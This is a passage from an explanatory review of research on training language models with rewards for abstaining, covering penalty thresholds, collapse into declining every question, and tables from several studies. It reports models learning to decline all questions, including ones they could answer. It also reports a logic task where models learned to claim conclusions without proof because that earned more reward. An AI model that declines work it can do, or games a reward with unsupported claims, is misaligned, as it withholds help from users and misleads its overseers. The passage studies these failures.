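Suppose a model always solves 70 of 100 problems, never solves the other 30, and is equally willing to attempt each one. Each solvable problem pushes it towards answering with a strength of 1, and each unsolvable one pushes it towards abstaining with a strength of λ. At λ = 9.4, the total is 70 − 282 = −212, so the model learns to decline all 100. At λ = 0.59, the total is about +52, so it learns to answer all 100. The two pushes are equal at λ = 70/30, or about 2.3. A model that could separate the two groups would answer the 70, decline the 30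 and score 70 points at any value of λ.

Bottman and Oblomkov measured this sharing in their main experiments, on logic and computer code. Before reinforcement learning, an update from one class of problems changed the model's verdict on the other class almost as much as on the first. They did not measure sharing for abstention, where it is probably incomplete. In the run at 1.25 times the critical penalty, the model declined to answer 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times out of eight, but only 1% of the rest.

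That run avoided collapse because the model improved. Within 40 steps, its accuracy on the training problems it answered passed the 75% threshold, after which answering scored more than abstaining. At four times the critical penalty, accuracy rose to 77% in one run and 80% in the other, short of the required 90%, and the model stopped answering in both runs between steps 40 and 80. A model that answers 1% of the time produces an answer in only about 8% of groups of eight, so it has little chance to learn that answering has become worthwhile.

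The "race" in the paper's title is between this improvement and the disappearance of attempts. A control experiment on the logic task supports this idea. The model could either prove that a conclusion didn't follow from the stated rules or claim without proof that it did. In some runs, a proof earned a reward only if it was valid. In matched runs, attempted proofs were rewarded at random, at the same average rate at the start. In nine pairs where the unproved claim initially earned more, five of the runs that required valid proofs recovered or stayed mostly honest, but all nine runs with random rewards collapsed. Bottman and Oblomkov ran no such control for abstention.

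### Tuning the reward for abstaining

A January 2026 study by Jha and colleagues shows a similar pattern. They kept the rewards for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and varied the abstention reward r, which gives a threshold of (1 + r) / 2. The table shows the results on MedMCQA for Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3-4B, which originally answered 46.8% and 67.5% of the questions correctly.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite: right | Granite: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: abstained |
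|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15% | 78% | 55.7% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% | 100% | 48% | 41% |

Granite's abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% as the threshold passed its average accuracy. Qwen's accuracy was above all four thresholds, and its abstention rate rose more gradually. These figures are rough, because the test set had only about 100 questions. Granite remained selective at a threshold of 0.5, where it answered 21 of every 100 questions and got 15 of those right.

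The same reward had no effect on Granite's abstention on MATH. The original model abstained on only 0.03% of the problems, so there were almost no abstentions to reward during training. With an abstention reward of −0.25, the trained model answered 66% of the problems correctly and 34% incorrectly, and abstained on none.

Jha and colleagues first trained a copy of the model on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know", so that it had some abstentions to learn from. After reinforcement learning, this copy answered 35% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined the other 39%. It outscores the model that never abstains only when λ is above about 3.9, and at those values both score far below a model that declines every question.

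### Why Reinforced Hesitation mostly avoided collapse

Mohamadi and colleagues' results differ from those on GSM8K partly because the penalties exceeded the critical value by different amounts. The accuracy of their unpenalised models gives a rough estimate of that value, though accuracy at the start of training would give a better one.

| Questions | Accuracy without a penalty | Estimated critical penalty | Result of higher penalties |
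|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 84% | 5.3 | Near-collapse and recovery at 10, collapse at 20 |
| MATH | 88.5% | 7.7 | 34% abstention at 10 |
| MedMCQA | 50% | 1.0 | 79% abstention at 2, 93% at 5, 99.6% at 10 |

On the logic puzzles, the model abstained on every question when the penalty was nearly four times the critical value, much as on GSM8K. On MATH, even the highest penalty was only 1.3 times the critical value. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that the race they describe explains the temporary crisis at λ = 10 on the puzzles. Mohamadi and colleagues had interpreted that crisis as the model learning where to abstain. Both explanations could be true, since the model recovered only on the easy puzzles.

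Average accuracy alone doesn't explain the medical results. At five times the estimated critical penalty, the model still answered 7% of the questions and got 87% of those right, above the 83% threshold. It had learned to pick out a small set of questions it could usually answer correctly. Its near-total abstention at λ = 10 may have been sensible, because answering would have required 91% accuracy and none of the medical models reached that on the questions they answered.

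The two studies also differed in the amount of training. The medical runs presented about 38,000 questions and the puzzle runs 80,000, compared with 6,400 in the GSM8K runs, and both used four times the GSM8K learning rate. The medical and puzzle models therefore had more opportunity to learn which questions to decline. The hard logic puzzles also contained more complicated statements, which a model could notice before trying to solve them. Grade-school problems may have fewer such clues. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, and the GSM8K results come from only six runs of one small model.

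Bottman and Oblomkov propose starting with a lenient reward and making it stricter later. For abstention, this would mean training a model at a penalty below the critical value until the share of its answers that are right exceeds the answer threshold for the developer's intended penalty. In three runs on their harder logic task, at least 67% of verdicts were honest throughout the strict phase when the model had first trained leniently. When the model trained strictly from the start, that share fell to between 4% and 15% and ended between 20% and 47%. They have not tested the schedule on abstention, but they cite KARL, a similar two-stage method whose developers found that a fixed three-way reward caused excessive abstention early in training, which then persisted.
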